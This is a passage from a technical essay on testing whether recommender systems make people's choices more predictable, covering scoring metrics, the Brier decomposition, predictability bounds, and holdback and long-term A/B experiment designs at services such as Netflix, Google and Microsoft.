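The effect of a shorter menu would matter in practice if recommenders gradually narrowed what people consume. The evidence that they do is mixed, partly because the question has two meanings. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024), which covers 144 studies, distinguishes the variety in what each person consumes from the variety in what everyone consumes together. If a service persuades people with very different habits to add the same five hits, the first can rise while the second falls.

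In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated both. They started from the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. Each simulation covered 24 months and used one of eight recommenders, which they retrained monthly. For each choice, a simulated user picked from a list of 20 recommendations with a fixed probability, the adoption rate, and otherwise chose for herself. The researchers tried adoption rates of 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100 per cent. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if consumption is spread evenly over items and approaches 1 if a few items account for nearly all of it.

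At the end of the 24 months, Last.fm users with higher adoption rates had spread their listening more evenly over the artists they played. On Amazon this effect was mild, and with some recommenders it appeared only at high adoption rates. As adoption rose, total demand generally became more concentrated on Amazon, while collective concentration changed little on Last.fm. In the most extreme Amazon case, the collective Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. With three of the eight recommenders, the average overlap between two Amazon customers' purchases more than doubled.

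Barlacchi and colleagues then followed each simulation through time, and found that individual consumption became steadily more uneven at every adoption rate. They conclude that the feedback loop narrows what individuals consume, and that the apparent gain in diversity is an illusion. This doesn't follow, because the same trend appeared at an adoption rate of zero, where nobody takes a recommendation. Two other things could explain it. When users chose for themselves, 40 per cent of their options were things they had already chosen often, so habits reinforced themselves. The Gini coefficient also tends to rise as a history grows, because someone who has played five artists once each scores zero whatever her tastes. Comparing adoption rates isolates the recommender's effect better, and mostly suggests that it makes individuals' consumption more varied and, on Amazon, the crowd more uniform.

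As in the earlier example of viewers whose tastes converge, a more uniform crowd mainly helps a model that ignores personal histories. A model that uses them may even do worse if each person's choices become more varied. The Gini coefficient is also a poor guide to predictability, since someone who plays two artists equally often scores zero but is easy to predict. Not all recommenders concentrate demand. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that Netflix's current system spreads viewing over more titles than its older algorithm would.

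### Is a shorter menu induced predictability?

Suppose the video service shows three titles per screen instead of ten, and the frozen predictor's accuracy rises from 25 to 60 per cent. Whether this counts as induced predictability depends on whether the term describes users' behaviour or the disposition behind it.

The argument for counting a change in behaviour, even when tastes stay the same, is that the system has made people's choices more predictable, which is all the definition requires. The company earns the same from a predictable click whether the viewer's tastes or her screen produced it. If the service never brings back the longer screens, a viewer who would have watched documentaries doesn't watch them, and it helps her little that her tastes haven't changed. Krueger and colleagues' idea of auto-induced shift doesn't require tastes to change either.

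On the other view, the term should apply only to changes that persist when the full menu returns. A service that offers a single title can predict every choice perfectly without changing its users' tastes. A measurement that doesn't distinguish this from a change in tastes is not much use for testing Russell's claim about preferences. The distinction also matters in practice because the service can restore the full menu in a day but may be unable to undo a new habit.

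The second view is better for testing Russell's claim, but the first effect still matters because the system also causes it and it may be the larger of the two. An effect that persists doesn't prove that tastes changed, because viewers also retain what they have learned about the titles. It makes sense to report the two effects separately, which requires an experiment.

### Standard menus

The experiment is to show people menus that stay the same while the rest of the service changes:

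1. Before the start date, set aside a pool of titles and divide it at random into menus of ten.
2. At fixed intervals, such as every three months, show each viewer in a random sample one menu that she has not seen before, with the titles in random order.
3. Rotate the menus among viewers so that each menu appears equally often in every round.
4. Score the frozen predictor on these choices alone, and count leaving without choosing as an eleventh option.

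Ignoring the eleventh option, suppose the weight of the viewer's favourite kind of title doubles from 3 to 6 during the year, while her everyday screens shrink from ten titles to three, always including one of that kind. The predictor's accuracy rises from 25 to 75 per cent on everyday screens, but from 25 to 40 per cent on the standard menus, where her favourite has 6 of a total weight of 15. So 15 points of the 50-point rise also appear on the standard menus, and the other 35 come from the shorter screens. If her weights had not changed, accuracy on the standard menus would have stayed at 25 per cent.

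The comparison doesn't depend on the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because any effect the titles on a menu have on one another is present in every round. Random assignment also avoids the kind of confounding that Chaney and colleagues described. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) reports that such confounding can badly mislead models of choice. The random slots described earlier keep one item's selection rule constant, while standard menus also keep the competing items the same.

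The KuaiRec dataset is a partial precedent. To build the fuller part of it, researchers controlled what 1,411 people saw until they had feedback on 99.6 per cent of all possible pairings of those people with 3,327 videos. This shows that a service can choose what people see on a large scale, but the researchers measured their preferences only once.

Repeating the measurement creates further problems. The service has to keep the pool out of its ordinary recommendations, or viewers will have watched some of the titles before they appear on a standard menu. The titles also get older, which may make choices among them easier or harder to predict. And recent recommendations can influence what viewers pick from a standard menu, just as they influence searches. To find out whether a change lasts, the service can return a random group to full-length screens for several weeks before showing them their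 next standard menu. If the model's accuracy for this group has returned to its starting level, the effect of the shorter screens carried over only temporarily.

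## How the choice of metric can create or hide a trend

Even if everyone chooses from the same menus all year, the same data can show predictability rising, falling or staying the same, depending on which score the analyst calculates. Suppose an analyst has two frozen predictors of whether viewers will click on recommended videos, and the share of recommendations that lead to a click rises from 50 per cent in January to 80 per cent in December. The constant predictor gives every recommendation a 60 per cent chance of a click, so it always predicts a click. The discerning predictor correctly predicts 70 per cent of clicks and 70 per cent of non-clicks, and always gives its guess a probability of 70 per cent.

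| Score, January → December | Constant predictor | Discerning predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% → 80% | 70% → 70% |
| AUC | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.7 → 0.7 |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.714 → 0.592 | 0.611 → 0.611 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.26 → 0.20 | 0.21 → 0.21 |
| Brier skill score | −0.04 → −0.25 | 0.16 → −0.31 |

The Brier score is the average of the squared-error loss that Tsoy and colleagues used. The skill score compares the predictor's Brier score with that of a forecast based only on that month's click rate, and it is negative if the predictor does worse.

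The constant predictor gains 30 points of accuracy, but its AUC stays at 0.5 because it makes the same prediction for every recommendation. The discerning predictor's accuracy doesn't change, but by December, always predicting a click would be more accurate. Real models can also do worse than such a baseline. In *Individual Text Corpora Predict User-Specific Knowledge* (2026), a language model used a body of text specific to each participant to predict which knowledge questions that person would answer correctly. Its accuracy was 54 per cent, while always guessing the more common outcome would have achieved 64 per cent.

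### What moves each score

| Score | Change in users that improves it | What else can improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | They pick the predictor's top option more often | One outcome becomes more common; menus get shorter |
| Hit rate at k | Their choices move into the predictor's top k | Viewing concentrates on hits; the candidate list gets shorter |
| AUC | Their clicks become easier to tell from their non-clicks | The mix of viewers changes |
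| Log loss, Brier score | They move towards options the predictor rated likely | Clicks become very common or very rare |
| Calibration | Their choices come to match the predictor's probabilities | The overall click rate drifts towards the average forecast |

Accuracy and the hit rate measure only whether the choice falls inside a cut-off. Suppose a predictor's top ten consists of a viewer's favourite title, ranked first, and nine others. If her chance of picking the favourite doubles at the expense of the other nine, accuracy doubles but the hit rate at ten stays the same. The choice of cut-off can also reverse a comparison. *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems* reports results for the best of a range of models on each of 11 datasets. The top suggestion was right 9 per cent of the time for Last.fm listeners and 7 per cent for users in a MovieLens dataset with a million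 ratings. With 20 suggestions, the hit rates were 25 and 39 per cent, so the MovieLens users looked more predictable. On three of the datasets, the top suggestion was never right, so a score based on it could not have shown a decline.

A change in the click rate alone doesn't affect AUC, but a change in the mix of viewers can. Suppose a predictor uses only how often each viewer clicks. A third of viewers click on 10 per cent of recommendations, a third on 50 per cent and a third on 90 per cent. The AUC across all viewers is 0.86. If the middle third cancel their subscriptions, it rises to 0.90, though the predictor is still no better than chance at identifying which recommendations any one viewer will click on. Calculating the AUC for each viewer separately and then averaging gives 0.5 in both cases.

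Log loss and the Brier score both use the full probabilities, but log loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily. If an event happens that the predictor gave a probability of 0.1 per cent, the log loss is 6.9, whereas the Brier loss cannot exceed 1. If one event in a hundred changes from one the predictor rated at 70 per cent to one it rated at 0.1 per cent, the average log loss rises by 0.066 and the average Brier score by 0.009. A few surprising choices can therefore keep log loss from showing an improvement that the Brier score would show.

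Calibration is the least informative metric for predictability. If the click rate rose from 50 to 60 per cent, the constant predictor's forecast of 60 per cent would become perfectly calibrated, although clicks would be almost as uncertain as before.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score has a standard decomposition that separates these effects. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, credits it to the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who published it in 1973. If F is the forecast probability and Y is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, then

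Brier score = Var(Y) − Var(E[Y | F]) + E[(F − E[Y | F])²].

The terms, in order, are:

- Uncertainty, which depends only on how common clicks are. If their share is ȳ, it equals ȳ(1 − ȳ).
- Resolution, which measures how much the click rate differs between events that received different forecasts. It counts in the predictor's favour.
- Reliability, which measures how far the forecasts are from the click rates that follow them. The name is confusing because a higher value is worse, and *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) calls it miscalibration instead.

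For the discerning predictor, January gives 0.25 − 0.04 + 0 = 0.21 and December gives 0.16 − 0.017 + 0.067 = 0.21. Uncertainty has fallen from 0.25 to 0.16 only because clicks are more common. The total stays the same because the other two terms together got worse by the same amount. In December, a click follows 90 per cent of the time when the predictor guesses a click and 63 per cent of the time when it guesses no click, but it still assigns these cases click probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent.

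Hebling Vieira's version of the decomposition has a separate term for the squared difference between the average forecast and the average outcome. In December this term is 0.064, which is nearly all of the miscalibration, so raising every forecast by the same amount would remove most of it.

Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, warns against comparing Brier scores between datasets with different event rates. In Hoessly's figures, forecasting 20 per cent for an event with a true probability of 10 per cent makes the expected score worse by 0.01. If the true probability rises from 10 to 20 per cent and the forecast rises with it, the expected score gets worse by 0.07, though the forecast is perfect both times. Small samples also add noise. In Hoessly's simulations, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, perfect forecasts of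 300 events typically scored between 0.144 and 0.190. A service that scored only 300 events a month could show an apparent trend of that size even if neither its users nor its predictor had changed.

Resolution helps with the frozen predictor's main weakness, which is that it can miss new patterns in people's choices. As *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out, resolution ignores whether forecasts point the right way, so a model that is always exactly wrong has the highest possible resolution. Suppose the predictor gives half of all viewers a 70 per cent chance of choosing the documentary and the other half 30 per cent, and is right about both. The first group's true chance then falls to 10 per cent and the second group's rises to 90 per cent. The Brier score gets much worse, going from 0.21 to 0.45, but resolution rises from 0.04 to 0.16. The rise in resolution shows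 that viewers have become more predictable in a way the predictor had not forecast. The method still misses changes among people who all received the same forecast. It also requires the analyst to group similar forecasts, and in small groups chance differences will count as resolution.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* derives the same split for every strictly proper score, including log loss. For log loss, the uncertainty term is the entropy of the overall click rate. In the example, this entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.500.

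### Baselines that keep up with the data

The usual way to correct for uncertainty is a skill score,

1 − (Brier score) / ȳ(1 − ȳ).

The denominator is the Brier score of a forecaster who predicts the average click rate for every event. A predictor does better than this only if its resolution exceeds its miscalibration, which is how *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) defines a useful forecast. The discerning predictor meets this condition in January but not in December.

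The analyst has to refit the baseline in every period. A frozen baseline that kept predicting January's 50 per cent would score 0.25 in both months, and the constant predictor's skill against it would rise from −0.04 to 0.20 only because the click rate changed. But refitting also removes from the skill score any change in the click rate that the deployed system caused by changing its users. Skill can also fall because the baseline is updated while the predictor stays frozen. The uncertainty term should therefore appear next to the skill score, so that readers can see the change that refitting removed.

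Popularity causes the same problem for recommenders. Suppose the ten most-watched titles account for 20 per cent of choices in January and 35 per cent in December, while the frozen predictor's hit rate at ten rises from 30 to 40 per cent. The predictor's lead over a baseline that recommends each month's ten most popular titles to everyone has then halved, from ten points to five. If the analyst uses January's list as the baseline for both months, and those titles have become less popular by December, the predictor's lead will seem to have grown.

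Some evidence suggests that a taste for popular items makes people easier to predict. *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems* divides users by how obscure their choices are. Those who preferred popular items tended to be more predictable, both by the paper's entropy-based estimate and by the best model's hit rate. If a service steers people towards popular items, the resulting rise in predictability is real, but predictions based only on a list of popular items can benefit from it, without any data about individuals.

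The analyst should limit the popularity baseline to titles on the frozen predictor's candidate list, because otherwise the baseline gains accuracy from new releases that the predictor cannot suggest. The analyst should also build the baseline from one group of viewers and score it on another, so that the choices used to build it don't inflate its accuracy.

### People's consistency as a yardstick

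People don't always give the same answer when asked the same question twice, so some of a model's errors in predicting their answers may reflect that inconsistency. Researchers who use language models to predict individuals therefore often report relative accuracy, which Toubia (2025) defines as the model's accuracy divided by people's agreement with their own earlier answers. In *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), about 2,000 Americans each answered more than 500 questions, and language models used those answers to act as their "digital twins". The twins correctly predicted 72 per cent of the answers they had not seen. People matched their own earlier answers 82 per cent of the time, so relative accuracy was 88 per cent.

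Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave them surveys and economic games. The participants repeated the surveys and games two weeks later. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic. Given a person's interview and other survey responses, the model correctly predicted 72.8 per cent of answers on a long-running social survey. Participants repeated their own answers 79.5 per cent of the time, which makes the model's relative accuracy 92 per cent.

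That figure sounds better than it is, because always giving the sample's most common answer was right 59.3 per cent of the time, a relative accuracy of 75 per cent with no knowledge of anyone in particular. A fairer calculation measures how far the model gets from that baseline to people's own consistency:

(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 67 per cent.

A model that knew only a person's demographic details scored 60.4 per cent, which is 76 per cent in relative accuracy but only 5 per cent on this other measure.

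Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, found a similar gap when they used the Twin-2K-500 data to reconstruct 12 behavioural studies. The twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which individuals differed from the average. Wang and colleagues note that randomly shuffling the simulated answers among participants would leave the overall distribution matching perfectly but remove all information about any particular person. A score based on matching distributions could therefore improve over a year without the model predicting any individual better.

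People's measured consistency also depends on the metric. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) subtracts the average answer to each question before comparing people's two sets of answers in Twin-2K-500, and finds a correlation of 0.61 between them. The 82 per cent agreement is a different measure on a different selection of questions, but part of it must come from answers that most people give.

Park and colleagues' economic games show that error and correlation can lead to different conclusions. Simulations built from interviews and surveys had about the same average error as those built from demographics alone, but their choices correlated less with people's real choices. Models trained on other participants' choices had the smallest errors, yet they gave nearly everyone the same answer.

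In a frozen-predictor test, the deployed system may change how consistent people are. Suppose accuracy rises from 60 to 66 per cent during the year and self-agreement rises from 80 to 88 per cent. Relative accuracy, the ratio of the two, is 75 per cent both times, so it hides the change the analyst is looking for. If instead accuracy stays at 60 per cent and self-agreement falls from 80 to 70 per cent because people become more erratic, relative accuracy rises to 86 per cent, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the system had made people more predictable.

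Dividing every month's accuracy by January's self-agreement avoids both errors, but it only rescales the raw score. It is better to report self-agreement separately, as a measure of predictability that doesn't need a model. The interval between the two rounds has to stay the same, because people agree with themselves less over longer periods. Park and colleagues compared two-week consistency on 131 of their questions with earlier reliability estimates from surveys two years apart, and the two-week figure was higher on 108.

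Self-agreement also depends on the base rate. Someone who answers yes at random half the time will agree with herself 50 per cent of the time. If she answers yes at random 80 per cent of the time, she will agree with herself 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always predicts yes would then be right 80 per cent of the time, so self-agreement isn't a strict ceiling on accuracy. Repeating a question is also harder for a video service than in a survey, because a viewer who picked a film a fortnight ago has probably watched it. The service could ask her which of several titles she would rather watch, but that measures what she says she wants instead of what she chooses.

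### Measures that need no frozen predictor

An analyst can also estimate predictability from a sequence of choices without training a model. Kulshrestha, Oliveira and colleagues, in *Web Routineness and Limits of Predictability*, did this for the web browsing of 2,148 Germans, and concluded that it was 85 per cent predictable on average. An earlier and much-cited study of human movement put the limit at 93 per cent. The standard method, which Xu and colleagues describe in their work on top-N recommendation, has three steps:

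1. For each position i in a person's sequence of n choices, find Λᵢ, the length of the shortest run of choices starting there that has not appeared earlier in the sequence.
2. Estimate the entropy as S = n log₂ n / ΣΛᵢ. Repetitive sequences have long runs that appeared before, so their entropy is low.
3. Let M be the number of different items, and solve for Π in S = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(M − 1).

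The last step uses Fano's inequality, which makes Π an upper limit on how often any method could predict the next choice correctly. The calculation assumes that a person's habits stay stable over the sequence, that the sequence is long enough to reveal them, and that only that person's past choices are available to predict the next one. Comparing months therefore requires sequences of equal length.

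*On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems* criticises step 3 because its result depends on the number of candidate items, M, and is too high when people are hard to predict. For example, a viewer who is equally likely to pick any of four titles has an entropy of 2 bits, and nobody can predict her choice more than 25 per cent of the time. But the formula gives a limit of 66 per cent when M is 10 and 86 per cent when M is 1,000.

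The paper proposes exp(−S) instead, with S in natural units, which gives the right answer of 25 per cent here. This estimate is a lower bound on predictability, because the average of −ln p over all options can't be smaller than −ln p for the most likely one. In two simulations with a known true limit, its typical errors were 0.08 and 0.03, compared with 0.40 and 0.28 for the Fano method. The advantage was smaller on 11 real datasets. Ranking them by the new estimate had a correlation of 0.91 with ranking them by the best model's hit rate, compared with 0.86 for the Fano method.

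But a lower bound can also show a false trend. Suppose a viewer picks her favourite title half the time and otherwise picks evenly among ten others, which makes the bound 16 per cent. If she drops nine of those ten and picks the remaining one the other half of the time, the bound rises to 50 per cent. Her entropy has fallen, so log loss could improve, but accuracy could not, because the best guess is still right only half the time.

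How the analyst records the sequence also affects how predictable a user appears. Kulshrestha and colleagues describe one version that records the main site in each slice of time, and another that removes immediate repeats. In their example, a user spends seven slices on site A, eight on site B, then one each on A and C. Guessing that the next slice will be the same as the last is right 13 times out of 16. After removing repeats, the sequence is A, B, A, C, and the same guess is always wrong. If people start watching longer films, they will appear more predictable in the time-slice version even if they choose films as they always did.

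Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) say in *Predictability of Complex Systems* that large changes in predictability often correspond to major changes in a system or its environment, and cite the effect of natural disasters on people's movements. This is a good reason to track predictability estimates over time, but the estimates can't identify the cause of a change.

Abeliuk, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Predictability of Recommender Systems Using Structural Complexity Metrics*, use a table of ratings with a row for each user and a column for each item. They disturb 10 per cent of the ratings by shuffling some among themselves and moving others to empty cells. They then use singular value decomposition to find the 50 strongest patterns in the disturbed table, and reconstruct the original from those patterns. If the table is very regular, a small disturbance should do little harm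 and the reconstruction error should be low.

They tested this on 20 datasets, each cut to about 100,000 interactions, and compared the error with the best result from 23 recommenders. Datasets with larger errors were harder to predict, but how strongly the two were related depended on the score. The correlation was −0.70 for a score that rewards placing a right item near the top of the list, and −0.38 for recall, the share of relevant items that appear in the list. A second measure from the same procedure, the average change in the strength of the patterns, gave the opposite result on three of the four scores, with datasets that were more sensitive to disturbance being easier to predict. Abeliuk and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity reflects structure that algorithms can learn from, but leave it to later work to establish when each measure is appropriate.

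The method assumes that a modest number of shared patterns explains most behaviour, and it largely ignores the order of choices. A table can therefore become more regular because users have become more alike, even if none of them has developed firmer habits. The paper tests the method across datasets and leaves data that change over time to future work, so nobody knows how well it would detect a trend within one service.

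### Scores to fix in advance

No single score is enough, but a small set can cover most of these problems:

1. The main score should be the frozen predictor's log loss, averaged for each viewer first, with a minimum probability for every option so that one surprise can't dominate a month.
2. Next to it should be the log loss of a baseline refitted every month, using the click rate for yes-or-no outcomes and popularity for choices among titles.
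3. A companion model's log loss should appear beside these two.
4. For yes-or-no outcomes, the analyst should report uncertainty, resolution and miscalibration separately, with the same grouping of forecasts every month.
5. Accuracy and a hit rate at one value of k are easy to understand, and each needs its trivial baseline beside it.
6. If the service can repeat questions, it should report self-agreement as a separate result.

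If the frozen predictor's log loss improves and the companion's loss also falls, the improvement is worth investigating as possible induced predictability. But if the refitted baseline improves by just as much, the most likely explanation is a change in the click rate or in popularity. Entropy-based and structural measures are useful secondary checks if the analyst keeps their settings fixed too.

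The analyst has to choose the metric, k and baseline before seeing the results, because four metrics, three values of k and two baselines give 24 possible scores. If nothing has changed, and each of ten independent scores has a 5 per cent chance of showing a significant rise, the chance that at least one does is about 40 per cent. Real scores overlap, which lowers that figure, but metrics can disagree even when the sample is large enough to rule out chance. For the constant predictor, a large sample would confirm that accuracy rose by 30 points, AUC stayed flat and skill fell. An analyst could then truthfully report only the accuracy or only the skill, depending on whether they already believed that recommenders make people predictable.

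An analyst can still try different scores on data from the months before the test, as long as the choice is final when the test begins. Anything added later should be labeled as a later addition. Park and colleagues registered their metrics and core analyses in advance, and state that the combined interview-and-survey simulations, the specially trained models and the measures of distortion were not in the original registration.

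## Designs that separate the system's influence from other causes

A well-chosen score can show that people's choices have become more predictable, but not that the deployed system made them so. To show the system's influence, the service has to estimate what the same people would have done without it. The most reliable way is to keep a randomly chosen holdback group on an older or neutral version and compare that group's predictability with everyone else's.

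### The full protocol

At the video service, the experiment would run as follows:

1. Train the frozen predictor on data from before the start date, and fix its inputs, its scoring code and the main score.
2. Randomly assign households to an exposed group and a holdback group. Assigning households instead of accounts keeps people who share a television together.
3. For a few weeks, give both groups the same version of the service and score the predictor on a first round of standard menus. The two scores should be about equal, and a large gap suggests a fault in the randomisation or the logs.
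4. For the next six months or a year, give the exposed group the deployed system, which goes on learning, and the holdback group the older or neutral version.
5. Put both groups in a common period, with the same version of the service and a second round of standard menus, and score the predictor on those choices.
6. Invite everyone from step 2 to the final round, including people who have cancelled.

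The estimate of the system's effect is

(E₁ − E₀) − (C₁ − C₀),

where E is the exposed group's average score, C is the holdback group's, 0 marks the first round of menus and 1 the second. Economists call this difference-in-differences.

Suppose the predictor's accuracy rises from 40 to 46 per cent in the exposed group and falls from 40 to 37 per cent in the holdback group. The system's effect is (46 − 40) − (37 − 40) = 9 percentage points. An analyst who looked only at the exposed group would report 6, because the predictor's ageing offset the other 3. The calculation assumes that accuracy in the exposed group would also have fallen by 3 points without the system. Random assignment makes that true on average, but the assumption might not hold if viewers had chosen whether to use the recommendations.

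Since both groups started at 40 per cent, subtracting 37 from 46 gives the same answer. Subtracting the starting scores too mainly affects precision, and can make it worse. If n people are split equally between the groups, each person's score has variance σ² in each round, and scores in the two rounds have correlation ρ, then the simple difference has variance 4σ²/n and the difference-in-differences has variance 8(1 − ρ)σ²/n. The difference-in-differences is more precise only if ρ is above one half, and scores based on a few menu choices per person may not be that strongly correlated. In a large sample, a regression that adjusts for the starting score is at least as precise as either method.

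Random assignment doesn't equalise what happens after the start date. If the deployed system gets people to watch more, the exposed group will have longer histories, so the analyst should also score the predictor on histories cut off at the start date. The analyst can train companion models on equal amounts of each group's menu choices to test whether the 9 points reflect less uncertainty or only a smaller mismatch. Because the companions share a design, much of their own error should cancel when the analyst compares their losses.

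The common period needs identical menus because a system can change the situations people are in as well as how they choose. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) describes the same problem in tests of AI assistants. Suppose 100 people ask one assistant to draft a routine email and 100 ask another. Both assistants produce a usable draft 90 per cent of the time, but the better one's drafts are more often excellent, which encourages its users to bring it harder tasks. In the next round its drafts are usable 72 per cent of the time, against 83 per cent for the weaker assistant, although it is at least as good at every kind of task. Li distinguishes the common-distribution effect, which compares systems on the same requests, from the induced-distribution effect, which compares them on the requests each one attracts and is what an ordinary randomised trial measures.

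A trial of a frozen predictor has the same weakness if it uses everyday screens. For an assistant, the equivalent of a standard menu is a fixed set of tasks, and the analyst should score only each person's first request, because later ones depend on the assistant's replies. Longer conversations may not add precision anyway. In a simplified model, Li multiplies how strongly replies affect the next request by how strongly requests affect the reply. If the product is below 1, the variance of the estimate shrinks as conversations get longer. If it is above 1, the variance grows exponentially, so it is better to recruit more people than to follow each of them for longer.

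### Google's post-period and cookie-cookie-day designs

Google's search advertising group faced a similar problem when it studied whether people learn to ignore advertisements. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain that a change to the ads affects clicks immediately and may also affect them more slowly by changing people's willingness to click. The slower effect is often much smaller. Seasonal changes and separate updates to the system shift the immediate effect enough to hide the slower one, and the group found it practically impossible to correct for those shifts with a statistical model.

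They solved this by adding a post-period. They randomly assigned browsers to two groups, using cookies (small files that identify a browser), and first treated both groups identically to check the randomisation. They then gave one group the new treatment for several months before returning both groups to identical treatment. This removed the immediate effect, so any difference that remained had to come from the earlier exposure. The common period in the frozen-predictor protocol works the same way. It should be fairly short, since people may lose a learned habit once the treatment stops.

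A post-period gives no results until the treatment ends. To measure learning during the treatment, Hohnhold and colleagues added a second experiment. Each day, it gave the new treatment to a fresh random sample of cookies from a large pool that otherwise stayed on the old treatment. They could then compare people who had seen the new treatment for months with people seeing it almost for the first time on the same day, which they call the cookie-cookie-day comparison. In ten trials that changed the number or ranking of ads, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve.

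*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked drove these changes in their willingness to click, and that Google halved the number of ads in mobile search as a result. Lasting changes in online behaviour can therefore be measured, and these were large enough to change a company's policy. But willingness to click is different from predictability, because people who learn to ignore nearly all ads become easier to predict while bringing in less revenue.

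The daily comparison would divide a rise in accuracy at the video service into two parts. Suppose the frozen predictor's accuracy on everyday screens is 37 per cent for viewers on the old version, 44 per cent for similar viewers who get the new version for one day, and 50 per cent for those who have had it for months. The new version then raises accuracy by 7 points immediately and by another 6 over months of exposure.

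Those 6 points may not reflect a change in viewers, because a recommender also adapts to each person. Someone who has used the new version for months gets screens based on months of her reactions to it, while a one-day visitor gets screens based on her reactions to the old version. Returning everybody to the old version in a post-period doesn't solve this, since that version also draws on what each viewer recently watched. In the sleep-reminder experiment that Luo and colleagues studied, the feed stayed different for weeks after the campaign for this reason. Google's designs therefore need standard menus to separate a change in viewers from a change in the data the recommender has on them.

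### Estimators that avoid a special set-up

The cookie-cookie-day design requires a service to plan ahead and keep reassigning people. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, developed a method at Microsoft that works with an ordinary two-group trial. If T is the treatment group's average, C is the control group's and t is the week of the trial, their estimate of what users have learned by week t is

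(Tₜ − T₁) − (Cₜ − C₁).

This design starts from the first week of exposure, whereas the full protocol starts before exposure. Tₜ and T₁ both include the immediate effect, so it cancels, and only later growth or decline remains.

In one trial on the MSN home page, Microsoft replaced a button for Outlook.com with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28 per cent, but the increase shrank rapidly from day to day. The researchers' method detected this decline (p = 0.008). They think people kept clicking because they expected the button to open Outlook.com, then learned that it no longer did.

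The method also needs fewer people than a staggered version of cookie-cookie-day, in which a new group switches to the treatment each week. The variance of the estimate is 8(1 − ρ)σ²/n for the two-group method, where ρ is the correlation between weeks, and 2kσ²/n for the staggered design with k groups. Over 12 weeks, with 13 groups and ρ = 0.5, the staggered design's variance is 6.5 times as large.

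The method gains precision by assuming that the treatment's immediate effect stays constant. Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore can't distinguish learning from a treatment effect that varies by season. They consider large variation of this kind rare in practice, but it is to be expected with a recommender that is still improving, because its screens in week 12 differ from those in week 1. Applied to everyday screens, the formula would count the recommender's improvement as learning by its users.

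In *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026) analyse trials that people join on different days. Each day they compare people who have had the treatment for some time with people who have just started it, then average these comparisons, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In 100 simulations based on click data from 41,768 users, their 95 per cent confidence intervals averaged 0.38 in width, against 0.76 for cookie-cookie-day and 1.08 for difference-in-differences. Sadeghi and colleagues found difference-in-differences more precise than cookie-cookie-day. It was less precise here, probably because it leaves out everybody who joins after the first day, and people joined throughout these trials.

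Simionato and colleagues also simulated a streaming service that inserts ads between programmes. Clicks per active user rose at first and then returned to about their old level, so the ads seemed harmless. But the ads had driven people away, and the total value of the remaining users had fallen. A frozen-predictor trial could go wrong in a similar way if the deployed system drove erratic viewers to cancel. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start but can't keep them alike if the treatment affects who leaves, so the protocol tries to bring cancelled viewers back for the final menus. If few of them return, the analyst must rely on weights or bounds.

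### The Netflix holdback

Netflix has run part of this protocol, in a trial with 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days between February and April 2025. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), all Netflix employees at the time, analysed the trial in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*. The control group kept the recommender as it was before the trial, while the treatment group got the normal service, including every improvement Netflix released during the trial. These were routine changes, such as new model designs and different weights for plays and ratings, and none targeted titles by popularity.

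The researchers divided titles into the 5 per cent with the most plays, the bottom half, and the moderately popular titles in between. The improved recommender shifted recommendations and viewing from the most-played titles to the moderately popular ones, with little change in the bottom half. The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares of all titles. The index fell by 5.7 per cent for recommendations and 1.2 per cent for viewing. Viewing hours rose by 0.37 per cent, and the number of different titles people played rose by 1.2 per cent. The share of first plays in each session that came from recommendations rose by 0.5 per cent.

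The trial froze the recommender for the control group, but nobody scored a frozen predictor on either group. The results therefore don't show whether people became more predictable, or even clearly suggest an increase or a decrease. A model that predicts from popularity would probably do worse when viewing spreads over more titles, but one whose input includes what is on the screen might do better, because people relied slightly more on recommendations.

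Two features of the trial would limit what a predictor's score could show. Both groups had a personalised recommender, so the comparison measures the effect of two months of improvements, not of personalisation. The groups also saw different screens throughout. In their theoretical model, Aridor and colleagues assume that 60 days is too short for people to change how they respond to a recommendation, which is the kind of change a frozen-predictor test is meant to find.

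The trial shows that a company can run a frozen version beside an evolving one for two months and detect effects of a fraction of a per cent. Netflix runs such trials periodically to measure its progress. Scoring a stored predictor on both groups would take little extra work, although using standard menus would mean changing what people see.

### Randomising the predictions themselves

A holdback tests a whole system at once. Researchers can also assign predictions at random and see whether they change what happens. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes CheckerBoard detection, a method for finding predictions that change which cases arrive later. For example, a lender that approves one kind of applicant may attract more of that kind.

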